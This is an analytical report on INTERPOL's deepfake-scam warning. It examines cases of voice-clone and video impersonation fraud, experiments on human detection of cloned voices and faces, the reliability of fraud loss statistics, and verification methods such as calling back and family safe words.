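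The known facts also fit a human accomplice or a recording of another woman crying. The voice was heard only briefly each time, and neither clip contained anything that only the real daughter would have known. The question about panic attacks had given Del Mastro a reason to expect a distressed and perhaps unfamiliar-sounding voice. Still, she had known her daughter's voice for 37 years and heard the caller's twice, so her recognition deserves some weight. A clone is plausible, and three seconds of public audio might have been enough to make it, but nobody has reported a recording that an expert could test.

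The voice, whether or not AI produced it, was on the line for only a small part of the day. The scam relied heavily on threats, an open telephone line and constant errands, none of which required AI.

### The online relationship: a fraud ring in Hong Kong

In October 2024, Hong Kong police announced the arrest of 27 people over romance scams that had allegedly taken more than US$46 million from men in several parts of Asia. The suspects, aged 21 to 34, included digital media and technology graduates, according to CTV News' *Deepfake romance scam raked in US$46 million from men across Asia*.

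A scam typically opened with a text message from an apparently attractive woman who said she had added the wrong number. The gang then built up a relationship with anyone who responded, with different departments handling different stages. Members were instructed in a training manual to learn about a man's view of the world, design a persona to suit it, win his trust with stories of failed relationships or businesses, and finally describe a happy future travelling together. They then steered him towards a fake cryptocurrency platform, which the gang had built with help from IT specialists overseas.

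Police told reporters that the gang first sent victims AI-generated photographs. When victims asked for a video call, the scammers used AI software to change their faces and voices into those of attractive women. A video call used to be a reasonable way to test an online relationship, but here it made the victims more confident in it.

The police description of the technology is probably reliable, although it was still an allegation at the time of the arrests. Officers raided the gang's premises and seized computers and more than 100 telephones, which gave them better access than police usually have in a deepfake case. It is much less clear how much of the US$46 million depended on AI, because that figure covers the entire scheme over about a year, including any victims who never asked for a video call.

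The gang invented the women and needed no sample of anyone's voice, so this was not strictly a deepfake scam, although the press and police called it one. The case supports INTERPOL's warning about realistic avatars but shows little about how easily criminals can copy a private citizen. The operation took at least 27 people. INTERPOL now says that bots can sustain such personas with little human oversight. If so, a similar operation might need far fewer people.

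### The false prime minister of Singapore

In a May 2026 case, scammers combined a fake business meeting with the impersonation of public figures. They appeared to target business professionals who had dealt with government officials, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). One victim received a WhatsApp message inviting him to meet Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, from an account using the Secretary to the Cabinet's photograph.

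The scammers sent an email asking for urgent funding connected with the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. It came from a private email service, but it included what looked like a government letter of guarantee with Wong's signature, promising repayment within 15 business days. The scammers also had the victim sign a non-disclosure agreement.

He then joined a Zoom conference that seemed to include Wong, foreign officials, representatives of financial companies and Singapore's president. The scammers introduced him as one of the private sector participants. At the end, the fake prime minister acknowledged his attendance, a personal touch that the Arup recording seems to have lacked. Someone posing as a lawyer contacted him afterwards, and he transferred at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million, according to Beltran's *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?*, 2026). He discovered the fraud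 on 14 May when he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet.

Police obtained footage of the conference, so the evidence of AI is stronger here than in any of the other cases. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) reports that the speech didn't match the speakers' lips and that all of it came through one Zoom account, which indicated that the scammers had laid false audio over recorded video. It also describes a distorted background and a partly hidden Zoom logo that didn't line up with the people in front of it.

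The police said that the scammers had edited some portions with AI, so parts of the conference may have been genuine footage with new sound. The greeting to the victim doesn't prove that they could imitate Wong live, because they knew who was coming and could have prepared it. The flaws were easy to see, so the forged letter, the choice of victim and his reluctance to question a prime minister probably contributed a good deal to the scam's success.

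## Whether people can recognise a cloned face or voice

The campaign also relies on Yasuhira's claim that red flags are disappearing. The best evidence on whether this is true of faces and voices comes from experiments in which people try to tell real recordings from fake ones.

Someone who answers a suspicious call has to work out whether the voice is human, whether it belongs to the person it sounds like, and whether the request is genuine. The answers can differ, since an actor imitating a nephew is human but isn't the nephew, and a real finance director can pass on a forged invoice in good faith. Victims lose money when they misjudge the request, but experiments mostly test whether people can judge the voice.

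### Human or synthetic?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans with commercial software from ElevenLabs. They gave the software each person's answers to only two prompts. In one experiment, 300 listeners heard single clips and labelled each one real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

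For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues made each clone from about four minutes of speech, and their listeners did worse. Fifty people called the clones human 58 per cent of the time and the real voices 62 per cent, a difference that could be chance. In a further experiment, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent. The researchers had removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from both the real and cloned recordings, so listeners lacked some cues that a phone call might offer.

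Lavan and colleagues also tested invented voices, which were not based on any real person. Listeners judged these to be human only about 40 per cent of the time. Invented voices were much easier to detect than copies of real ones, although the software dates from 2024 and the gap may have narrowed since. The result is relevant to INTERPOL's example of an online relationship, where the partner may not exist.

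Older research also found that people are only moderately good at telling real media from fakes. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues of 56 studies with 86,155 participants. Across all types of media, people classified 55.5 per cent of items correctly. They did best with audio, at 62 per cent.

Müller and Choong's own study was an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2 per cent of the fakes, only slightly fewer than the 72.9 per cent in a 2021 version of the game. That seems to contradict Yasuhira, but detection rates varied widely between systems. Players caught about 75 per cent of fakes from one traditional type of system, 65.9 per cent from systems that work like large language models, and only 61.3 per cent from commercial services, so scammers can make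 their fakes harder to detect by choosing different software.

The larger change was in how often players recognised genuine speech. They correctly judged 72.7 per cent of real recordings to be real in 2021, but only 64.1 per cent in 2026.

If one in every 100 worrying calls that seemed to come from a relative used a clone, someone with these players' error rate would probably catch it, but would also reject about 36 of the 99 genuine calls. Only about one in 50 of the calls they rejected would be a clone. In practice, people are much less suspicious of their relatives than players are in a game where half the clips are fake, so they would reject fewer genuine calls but miss more clones.

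Yasuhira's claim is roughly right for voices if it means that red flags are becoming harder to notice. In most of these tests, listeners still do somewhat better than guessing, but not well enough to rely on their judgment when deciding whether to make a bank transfer.

### The right person?

A cloned voice can sound human without sounding like the person it copies. In another experiment, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, without mentioning AI, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener answered "same" for 83 per cent of pairs with a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, 100 per cent of pairs with two real clips of one speaker, and 11 per cent of pairs with two different people who had similar voices.

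Tang and Groh (2026) found a lower figure in *VIPBench*, a much larger study. Their 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 public figures and judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 59 per cent of the time. They recognised two real recordings of one person only 69 per cent of the time. The real speech came from interviews and podcasts, in which the same speaker can sound quite different from one occasion to the next. In both studies, listeners accepted clones roughly five-sixths as often as they accepted the genuine speaker.

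Some clones were much worse than others. For about a quarter of the clone pairs, most of Tang and Groh's listeners thought the two voices belonged to different people. A scammer who makes one clone of a stranger's son's voice may get a bad one, and may not know the voice well enough to notice.

However, these listeners heard the real voice and the clone a few seconds apart, whereas a mother answering the telephone has to compare the caller's voice with her memory. In Tang and Groh's study, listeners also failed to name the speaker in more than three-quarters of trials, so most judgments were about people they didn't recognise.

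### Voices people know well

Some research suggests that people who know a voice are harder to fool with a clone than strangers are. In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the real recordings. The 47 listeners who knew the voices rated the clones lower than the recordings or about the same. They apparently noticed something that strangers missed, but a listener can find a voice slightly less trustworthy without concluding that it is fake.

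A small pilot study, *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), is also mildly encouraging. Participants responded faster to voices they knew and gave them lower similarity scores than strangers' voices, perhaps because they could compare the details more precisely.

Other results suggest the opposite. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) review an experiment in which participants recognised a clone of a university professor as fake in only 37 per cent of cases, even though they knew the professor. Hope McVean, a Lancaster University doctoral student, describes a preliminary study of 120 people in *Synthetic celebs fabricated family*, an article published by the British security research centre CREST. Listeners identified about 73 per cent of the AI-generated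 samples of Linus Sebastian, who has a limited fanbase, but only 63 per cent of those of Donald Trump.

With only two speakers, that difference may simply mean that the Trump clone was better. But one listener decided that the speaker must really be Trump because he seemed like an "idiot", which suggests another explanation. Familiarity with Trump had given this listener an expectation of how he would come across, as well as knowledge of his voice, and the clone met that expectation.

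The closest experiment to a family emergency scam is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), in which researchers staged scam calls with 14 people, in seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair volunteered a voice for cloning, and the other received a call in that voice that appeared to come from a trusted number. The researchers found the combination highly persuasive. Because the study was small and relied on participants' accounts, it can't show how many people would pay, or separate the effect of the voice from that of the number.

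Familiarity with a voice probably helps people who are comparing voices carefully, but helps much less when they already believe they know who is calling. Del Mastro's certainty that she had heard her daughter is therefore better evidence that the voice was persuasive than that it was an accurate copy.

### Faces and video calls

The evidence on faces is less directly relevant to scams because much of it comes from still photographs. Lavan and colleagues cite several studies in which people judged AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. But in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), participants could tell real from synthetic better than chance for both faces and voices. Participants who were better with faces weren't generally better with voices, so someone who reliably spots fake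 profile pictures may not spot a fake voice as easily.

Results for video vary widely. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did only slightly better than chance with videos of people talking, and another in which they distinguished real political speeches from fabricated ones at least 80 per cent of the time. But politicians are unusual subjects, because viewers have seen them often and have some idea of what they would say.

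There is little comparable evidence on live video calls, where the software has less time to correct its mistakes. Visible mistakes don't necessarily save the victim. Police who examined footage of the Zoom conference with the false prime minister of Singapore found speech that didn't match the speakers' lips and a distorted background, but the victim still paid at least S$4.9 million. Unlike the victim, who thought he was meeting his country's leaders, the police knew they were looking at a fraud.

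### From the laboratory to the telephone

Most participants in these experiments were calm, had nothing to lose and knew that some recordings might be fake, whereas a victim usually has no such warning. Barrington and colleagues accept that people may pay less attention to voices in real life and so be easier to fool. Their experiment on identity partly avoids this problem because they hadn't told the listeners about AI; most of those listeners accepted the clones.

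Poor call quality also makes detection harder. Terblanche, Harrison and Gully (2021) played real and synthetic speech as it would sound over a mobile network, over an internet call and with background noise. Listeners heard less difference between the two under these conditions. The synthetic voices in that study are now dated, but a bad connection can still hide flaws in a newer clone, and the scammer can blame the connection for any flaws the listener notices.

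The effect of fear is less certain. Gohsen and colleagues asked 30 people to remember an item from a moment earlier while judging real and cloned newsreaders. This light memory task didn't generally make them less accurate, and they did better when they watched related news footage while listening. But the task doesn't produce the fear of hearing that a daughter has been kidnapped, so the study provides little evidence about panic.

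In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) used more realistic material, the opening lines of scam calls about bank fraud, tax and prizes. Their 22 participants labelled only 37.5 per cent of the clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. Many took pauses and filler words as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had written the same "ums" and "uhs" into the scripts for both the AI voices and the human readers. The exact figure means little because the study had so few participants and only two human readers. The AI voices were also stock voices, not clones. Participants' reliance on filler words still matters, because scammers can easily add them to their scripts too.

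Victims have some advantages over participants in experiments. A clip in an experiment typically lasts a few seconds, while a telephone call can go on for minutes and the victim can ask questions. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* reports a follow-up with 30 listeners, whose median accuracy was 56.7 per cent for scripted clips and 76.7 per cent for unscripted ones. The researchers suggest drawing a suspicious caller into a longer conversation with open-ended questions.

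This suggestion is reasonable but rests on limited evidence. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. All the clones came from text typed into a voice generator. If a scammer uses voice conversion, a real person supplies the hesitations and emotion, so unscripted speech may no longer help listeners detect the clone. Open-ended questions could still work because the impostor doesn't know the answers.

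A real scammer may also have worse recordings than the researchers did. Lavan and colleagues had four minutes of clean speech for each voice and regenerated clips that had obvious faults. Someone cloning a teenager's voice from a noisy holiday video may get a poorer result and can't correct it during a live call. But a mother who hears a few seconds of sobbing, as Del Mastro did, has very little to judge. The advantages of a real call mostly help people who are already suspicious enough to keep the caller talking.

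### Looking for faults or checking the request

INTERPOL's campaign tells people to validate, but other official advice also tells them to look for signs of a fake. *Deepfake Media Scams*, a 2025 leaflet from the FBI and the American Bankers Association, lists several: blurry or distorted facial features, too much or too little blinking, hair or teeth that don't look real, unnatural shadows, a flat voice, and sound that is out of step with the picture. Analysing the sound and pictures is also one of the three steps in the advice from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency.

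Looking for faults is free and doesn't require anyone to hang up on a frightened relative. It can also help when there is nobody to ring, as with a video of a minister promoting an investment or a romantic partner who exists only online. Many fakes are still crude, and even criminals with good software can be careless. A viewer who had noticed the mismatched lips in the Singapore conference would have had good reason not to pay.

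The main risk is that a good fake passes the check. Someone who has looked at the teeth, counted the blinks and found nothing wrong may trust the caller more than before, and a scammer with better software benefits from that trust. Finding a fault is a good reason to stop, but people shouldn't go on just because they found none. A hurried reader of the leaflet's list might miss that distinction.

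Lists of faults also go out of date. Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone* (2026) examined six commonly repeated signs of a cloned voice and judged three technically obsolete. One was a noticeable delay, which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security still lists on its website. According to the article, one voice conversion system now adds only about 20 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, far less than the delay of a normal mobile call. Two more signs, missing breaths and missing background noise, weren't on the agency's page, and Notebookcheck found no source for them.

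Barrington and colleagues' results support some of this scepticism. Their participants mentioned background noise 79 times when explaining their choices, but it had no significant effect on performance. The listeners who did worst often cited breathing as a clue. Accent and pace of speech may be more useful, though that finding comes from comparing what the best and worst performers said about their own methods.

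Practice helps a little. In a 2023 experiment at University College London, described by The Decoder, hearing examples of fakes beforehand raised accuracy by an average of only 3.84 per cent. Müller and Choong's players learned the right answer after every clip. They were correct 67 per cent of the time in their first five rounds and 71 per cent after more than 15, and they stopped improving at around 20 rounds. A leaflet gives no feedback, so it would probably help less.

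INTERPOL's advice to validate avoids these problems, and it also works when the caller is genuine. A father who doubts his daughter's voice can call her back and find out whether it was her, whereas listening harder may only increase his doubt. Müller and Choong worry most that people are losing trust in real speech, and they want awareness campaigns to address excessive suspicion as well as fakes. A campaign that only told people how good clones have become could deepen that distrust.

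The two kinds of advice are compatible, and the FBI leaflet contains both. It tells readers to stop and think, verify requests through trusted numbers, and agree on codewords with loved ones. Separately from its list of visual faults, it lists red flags that include fear or urgency, unexpected requests for money or secrecy, and uncharacteristic messages from someone the reader knows. These red flags will stay useful for longer than the visual faults, because scammers need most of them to get paid, however good the software becomes. Real emergencies can show the same signs, so the red flags are reasons to check but don't prove fraud.

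### What a detector can do during a call

In tests, software is better than people at recognising synthetic speech. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5 per cent of the time. The abstract of their paper gives this as the accuracy across all conditions, and Notebookcheck repeated it, but in the detailed results accuracy was 83.7 per cent for fakes from systems that work like large language models. Those fakes are also among the hardest for people to catch.

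Even 94.5 per cent may be too low for everyday calls. If the detector made errors equally often on real and fake speech, and one worrying call in 100 used a clone, about six out of every seven alarms would be false, and many people would learn to ignore them. Müller and Choong acknowledge that the detector may also perform worse on a cloning system that is new to it. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* (2025), which deals with recordings used as evidence, describes reliable detection as "largely unresolved" because new cloning methods keep appearing. Forensic experts at least have time to study a recording and compare it with others, unlike someone taking a call.

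Barrington and colleagues point out that detection tools typically analyse speech after the event, which is too late for someone still on the telephone. A tool that worked during the call would have to listen to private conversations, and if it missed a clone, it could wrongly reassure the victim.

Video calls offer more to examine. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, propose estimating where the other person is looking and comparing this with what is on that person's screen. The method uses the live connection, since the eyes in a recording would not be expected to follow what appears on the screen.

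Another approach is to ask the caller to do something that the software may struggle to draw. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested this in 108 live sessions with two freely available face-swapping tools. A program prompted random actions, such as turning the head, changing expression or covering part of the face, while detectors analysed the picture. Some of the actions provided little or no benefit. The system was designed for remote identity checks, such as those banks carry out when they open accounts online. An employee who asks a supposed finance director to wave a hand in front of his face does not have the detectors' help. If the picture breaks up, that is an important warning sign, but a smooth wave is very weak evidence that the caller is genuine.

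A detector also can't show whether a request is genuine. An accurate detector would pass a human accomplice who sobs convincingly on the phone. Lavan and colleagues note that some people who have lost the ability to speak now use synthetic copies of their own voices, and the same detector would flag their genuine calls.

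## How common deepfake scams are and how far the figures can be trusted

INTERPOL's campaign assumes that private citizens are now regular targets of deepfake scams. The figures that usually accompany this claim are large, but many of them measure something broader. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- money lost to fraud of any sort
- money lost to impersonation scams, with or without AI
- money lost to scams in which criminals used AI for anything, even translating a message
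- money lost to scams in which the victim saw or heard a deepfake

Only the deepfake figure would test the premise directly, but it is the hardest to obtain because victims often don't know whether they heard a cloned voice. Counts of losses also leave out people who were targeted but lost no money, such as a grandmother who hangs up on the caller.

### The estimate of US$442 billion

INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), which came out seven months before the campaign, puts worldwide losses to financial fraud in 2025 at US$442 billion. INTERPOL calls this "one estimate" and warns that under-reporting makes the total hard to calculate. The figure comes from a survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-prevention software (Feedzai, 2025).

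The estimate covers all scams. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025) reports on a survey of 46,000 adults in 42 markets, of whom 57 per cent had experienced a scam in the previous 12 months and 23 per cent had lost money. Shopping scams, which seldom require a cloned voice, were the most common type and affected 54 per cent of victims.

The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *State of Scams New Zealand Report* explains that the New Zealand survey was a 15-minute online questionnaire for 1,000 members of a research panel, weighted to represent the adult population. Weighting can correct for things like age, but panel members may still spend more time online than other people and so meet more scams. A few respondents who report very large losses can also strongly affect any estimate of total losses from a survey of this size.

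INTERPOL also gets the date slightly wrong by implying that the figure covers the whole of 2025. The alliance published its results on 7 October 2025 and had asked about the previous 12 months.

A year earlier, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (2024) had put global losses at US$1.03 trillion, using answers from 58,329 people. The later estimate of US$442 billion is less than half that, but INTERPOL believed fraud was increasing that year, so a change of method is a more likely explanation than a real fall in losses. The US$442 billion figure shows that fraud is an enormous problem, but it doesn't measure how much of it involves deepfakes and can't establish a trend.

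### The claim that AI makes fraud 4.5 times as profitable

In the same assessment, INTERPOL put the profits of AI-enabled fraud at 4.5 times those of fraud without AI. The source, cited in a footnote, is a study of cryptocurrency scams by Chainalysis, a company that sells software for tracking cryptocurrency payments.

*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), which Chainalysis's head of cyber threat intelligence submitted to a US Senate committee, explains the calculation. Blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments, sometimes show a scam operation paying a Chinese vendor of AI tools, including face-swapping software, other deepfake technology and large language models. Operations with visible links to such vendors took $3.2 million on average, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for operations without visible links.

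"Profitable" is slightly inaccurate because these amounts are revenue, from which a large operation has to pay for staff, premises and software. The comparison group also includes scammers who use AI, since Burns Koven acknowledges that many buy AI tools through traditional payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see on a blockchain.

A more serious problem is that big gangs are probably more likely than small ones to buy AI tools. According to the same testimony, scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and scams that used phishing kits were 688 times more effective. Ready-made accounts surely help, but it is hard to believe that they would multiply a small gang's income by more than 200. These ratios probably reflect how large and professional the buyers are, and the 4.5 figure may too.

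The study also suggests that AI mainly helps scammers collect more payments, rather than larger ones. The AI-linked operations had a median daily revenue of $4,838, against $518 for the others, and received 35.1 payments per day, against 3.89. Both figures are about nine times as high. If AI had mostly made victims hand over larger sums, the difference in revenue should have been greater than the difference in the number of payments. Burns Koven thinks AI lets scammers manage more victims at once, but she also thinks it makes the larger scams more persuasive.

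The Chainalysis study is weak evidence about scam phone calls to families. A single operation in the study could be a fake investment platform with many victims, whereas a caller who demands a cash transfer from a mother leaves no trace on a blockchain. The study also did not measure whether parents are more likely to pay after hearing a cloned voice.

The figure lost these qualifications as it spread. In the press release for its assessment, INTERPOL stated as fact that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, without mentioning Chainalysis or cryptocurrency. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* then attributed the figure to "investigators", which makes it sound like a finding from police cases.

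### Why police in Southeast Asia record so few cases

Some police forces, however, have recorded very few cases. For *Forged Realities*, INTERPOL asked police in Southeast Asia how many synthetic media cases they had recorded in the past year. Laos reported none, Cambodia three, and the Philippines seven out of 10,004 cybercrime cases, or about one in 1,400. Some of these may not have been scams, because synthetic media cases can also involve deepfake pornography or disinformation.

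INTERPOL considers these numbers low relative to the perceived threat. If the main reason is that police file deepfake scams under broader categories, counts should rise sharply as soon as a force starts recording AI use separately, and a search of old files should find uncounted deepfake scams.

A new category would help much less if most victims never realise that a deepfake fooled them. Recorded cases would then mostly be those with good surviving evidence, such as footage of a video conference. Police who raided a gang would find deepfakes that its victims had never mentioned.

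Deepfake scams may also simply be rare. In that case, counts should stay low even after police add a category for them and train officers to use it, and experts who examine a random sample of recorded scam calls should find few cloned voices.

Where victims live could also affect the figures for Laos and Cambodia. According to INTERPOL, scam centres generally defraud people in other jurisdictions. If a gang in Cambodia cloned a son's voice to defraud his father in Japan, the father would report it to Japanese police, so Cambodia could host many deepfake scammers while recording hardly any cases.

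### What the FBI's complaints show

US data allow a partial test of these explanations. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the first edition to track AI separately, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with total losses of $20.877 billion. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that 22,364 of these complaints, with losses of $893 million, were related to AI.

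That is about one complaint in 45, roughly 30 times the share in the Philippines. The difference supports the explanation that police miss deepfakes when they have no category for them. But Americans may also encounter more of these scams, and the two counts don't measure quite the same thing.

iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the FBI's figures as a count of complaints that referenced AI. The count might therefore include complaints about a scammer who used a chatbot, or even about a fake investment company that claimed AI chose its shares. Some people will also have mistaken a human actor's voice for AI. But the FBI warned that its figures could be too low, and victims who didn't notice a clone had no reason to mention one.

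The table below compares the losses that iTnews and SecureWorld report for complaints that mentioned AI with the totals for each type of crime in an IC3 brochure.

| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Romance scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
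| All complaints | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

Investment scams account for about 70 per cent of the AI-related losses, and they cause large losses with or without AI. This raises the average loss for AI-related complaints, which was about $40,000, compared with $21,000 for all complaints. The difference therefore doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer can take.

PPC Land reports that, by the FBI's figures, "distress scams" that use voice clones to fake a family emergency cost victims more than $5 million in 2025, less than 1 per cent of all AI-related losses. If each family had lost $5,400, as Deborah Del Mastro's did in California, about 900 families would have been affected nationwide.

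The true figure is probably higher, because many victims never complain to the FBI. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) gives a total more than three times the FBI's, based on a survey of more than 5,100 adults.

*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (Pacifici, 2026) reports an even higher estimate, $148.2 billion, from the Consumer Federation of America. This is about seven times the FBI's total, and both figures rose by almost exactly the same percentage over the year. That suggests the federation multiplied the FBI's figure by a constant, in which case its estimate isn't independent evidence.

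Even if losses to scams using AI clones of relatives were seven times what the FBI recorded, they would total around $35 million. Reported losses alone to scammers posing as government officials were $797.9 million, according to IC3. The family emergency scam in INTERPOL's campaign is real, but on this evidence it accounts for a very small part of what Americans lose to fraud.

The FBI's figures are strong evidence that ordinary people lose money to scams involving AI, but much weaker evidence that criminals regularly copy ordinary people's voices and faces. INTERPOL does report a rise over the past two years in fake kidnappings that use AI-generated images and videos of the victim's loved ones, but it gives no number of cases.

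Yasuhira warns that anyone can fall victim, but older adults seem to account for a larger share of AI-related losses than of losses overall. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that they accounted for $352 million, or 39 per cent, of the AI-related losses. Their share of all losses reported to the FBI in the previous year was about 30 per cent, based on figures that Burns Koven and INTERPOL cite. This doesn't show that older people are easier to fool with a deepfake, because they often have more savings to lose.

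### Survey and vendor figures

INTERPOL's study *Forged Realities* repeats a claim by the company Sumsub that deepfakes increased by 245 per cent worldwide in 2024 and made up 7 per cent of all fraud attempts. One of the study's two peer reviewers worked for Sumsub.

Sumsub sells identity verification, which banks use, for example, when a customer opens an account online. Its staff are well placed to see deepfakes that criminals use to get past these checks, but they don't hear scam calls to grandparents. The number of deepfakes they find could also rise because Sumsub has more customers or a better detector. An increase of 245 per cent can also start from a very low base.

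This kind of data can differ widely from police records. Sumsub reported that Cambodia and Singapore had the second-largest increase in deepfake fraud in 2024, yet Cambodian police reported only three synthetic media cases to INTERPOL. Both reports can be right, because a bank that rejects a fake face during an identity check may never tell the police.

The claim that scammers have targeted 28 per cent of UK adults with cloned voices comes from a 2024 survey of about 3,000 people. Starling Bank, a British online bank, commissioned it while promoting its own campaign for safe phrases. The survey asked whether an AI voice-cloning scam had targeted respondents in the previous year, so it measures what people believe happened to them. Some respondents may have missed a cloned voice, since listeners in experiments often fail to recognise clones even when they know some of the voices are fake.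 Others may have just learned about voice cloning and wrongly decided that an odd call was an example.

The 77 per cent in CaraComp's headline about INTERPOL's warning probably comes from a 2023 survey by McAfee, which sells security software. McAfee questioned about 7,000 people in seven countries. Roughly one in ten said that a voice-cloning scam had targeted them personally, and 77 per cent of that group said they had lost money. People are more likely to remember a call, and to find out that it was a scam, if it cost them money. Those who ignored a call from an unknown number never heard the cloned voice. INTERPOL's assessment cites an unrelated 77 per cent, the share of business leaders who told the World Economic Forum that fraud had increased.

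At least one of the two surveys' voice-cloning figures, as people usually read it, must be far too high. If 28 per cent of British adults were targets in a year and 77 per cent of targets lost money, more than a fifth of British adults lost money to voice clones in that year. Gallup found that only 6 per cent of American adults were victims of any financial scam in 2025. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance found 23 per cent worldwide, but that included every type of scam, including fake online shops.

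### Are deepfake scams becoming more common?

Overall fraud has grown in several countries. Losses reported to the FBI rose from nearly $4 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024, according to INTERPOL, and then to almost $21 billion in 2025. INTERPOL also cites the City of London Police, who reported a 33 per cent annual rise in British losses, to about US$3.5 billion. In Singapore, however, losses fell in 2025, to about US$721 million, even though voice-cloning and face-swapping tools kept improving. Total losses depend on many things besides AI, including how quickly banks and police can stop a payment, so they are a poor measure of the number of deepfakes.

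INTERPOL's own measure is the number of alerts and requests about fraud suspects that member countries circulate through it, which rose by 54 per cent between 2024 and 2025. INTERPOL presents the increase as a sign both of how serious fraud has become and of better police cooperation, but it is impossible to tell from the number alone how much is due to each. The figure covers financial and commercial fraud generally, with no separate count for AI.

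Deepfake scams have probably become more common, given how cheap the tools now are and how many police forces have started to report cases. But the FBI has published only one year of data on AI, which is too little to show a trend. Its 2026 figures will add a second year, but an increase will be hard to interpret. Campaigns like INTERPOL's teach people that a caller's voice may be a clone, so more victims will mention AI in their complaints even if scammers use it no more often.

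## Checking who is calling: waiting, calling back and family safe words

A check exposed the fraud at Arup, the impersonation of Singapore's prime minister and the fake kidnapping of Deborah Del Mastro's daughter, but only after the victims had paid. INTERPOL's slogan is based on the idea that pausing and checking defeats this kind of scam.

"Wait. Validate" can mean waiting, calling back or asking for a safe word. Waiting relieves the pressure to pay but doesn't show who is calling. Calling back on a number or channel the caller didn't choose can show whether the real person made the request. Knowing the safe word is good evidence of a caller's identity only as long as nobody else has learned it.

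### Waiting

Friends Against Scams, a programme of National Trading Standards in Britain, recommends a fixed rule of waiting an hour before answering any urgent request for money. The reasoning is that a delay defeats a scam without doing much harm in a real emergency. This is mostly true when the request is for money, since a stranded son can usually manage for an hour. A fixed rule also means that his father doesn't have to decide, while upset, whether the request can wait.

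The first hour seems to matter. McAfee's *The State of the Scamiverse 2025* (2025) describes a survey on online scams in which scammers did their damage in less than an hour in 64 per cent of cases. Within an hour, 56 per cent of targets realised that it was a scam. Some of them probably realised only because their money had gone, so the survey does not show that an hour's wait would have saved most of them.

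Scammers also demand secrecy, and waiting does not address that. CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission warned in November about callers who pose as grandchildren and insist that the victim act quickly and tell no one. A grandmother who waits an hour without talking to anyone may spend it worrying and still pay.

The hour is more useful if she spends it talking to somebody, but people often don't. In the Australian bank CommBank's study *A simple conversation could help stop a scam, new CBA research says* (2026), 33 per cent of respondents hadn't thought it necessary to speak with someone, and 34 per cent said embarrassment had stopped them. Talking doesn't always stop a scam, because the other person may believe the story too. Del Mastro's husband joined her during the call and sent $2,900 himself.

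Some scams can succeed even after a long wait. The finance director in Singapore had two days between the first message and his transfer. In a fake kidnapping, the caller treats any delay as disobedience, and few parents would wait an hour to protect a few thousand dollars if they thought their daughter might be hurt. They need a check they can make quickly while they are still frightened.

### Calling back

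To call back, the person hangs up, rings the relative on the number saved in their own contacts and asks about the request. Friends Against Scams says this takes about a minute. The number must not come from the suspicious call or message. In CommBank's *3 AI-driven scams to watch out for*, panellist Sarv Girn advises more generally against going back to the channel that is asking for data or a payment.

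Calling the person back needs no preparation, and it works however good the voice clone is, because copying a daughter's voice doesn't let a scammer answer her phone. If her father calls her number and she knows nothing about the request, the scam fails. If she confirms it, he knows the request is hers, although someone may have deceived her too.

The method has several weak points:

*Question EVERYTHING*, advice from the police and crime commissioner for Surrey, England, warns that scammers can make a call appear to come from a relative's phone. This fools people who rely on the name on the screen to check who is calling. Calling the relative back normally still works, because faking the number shown on an incoming call doesn't redirect the outgoing one.

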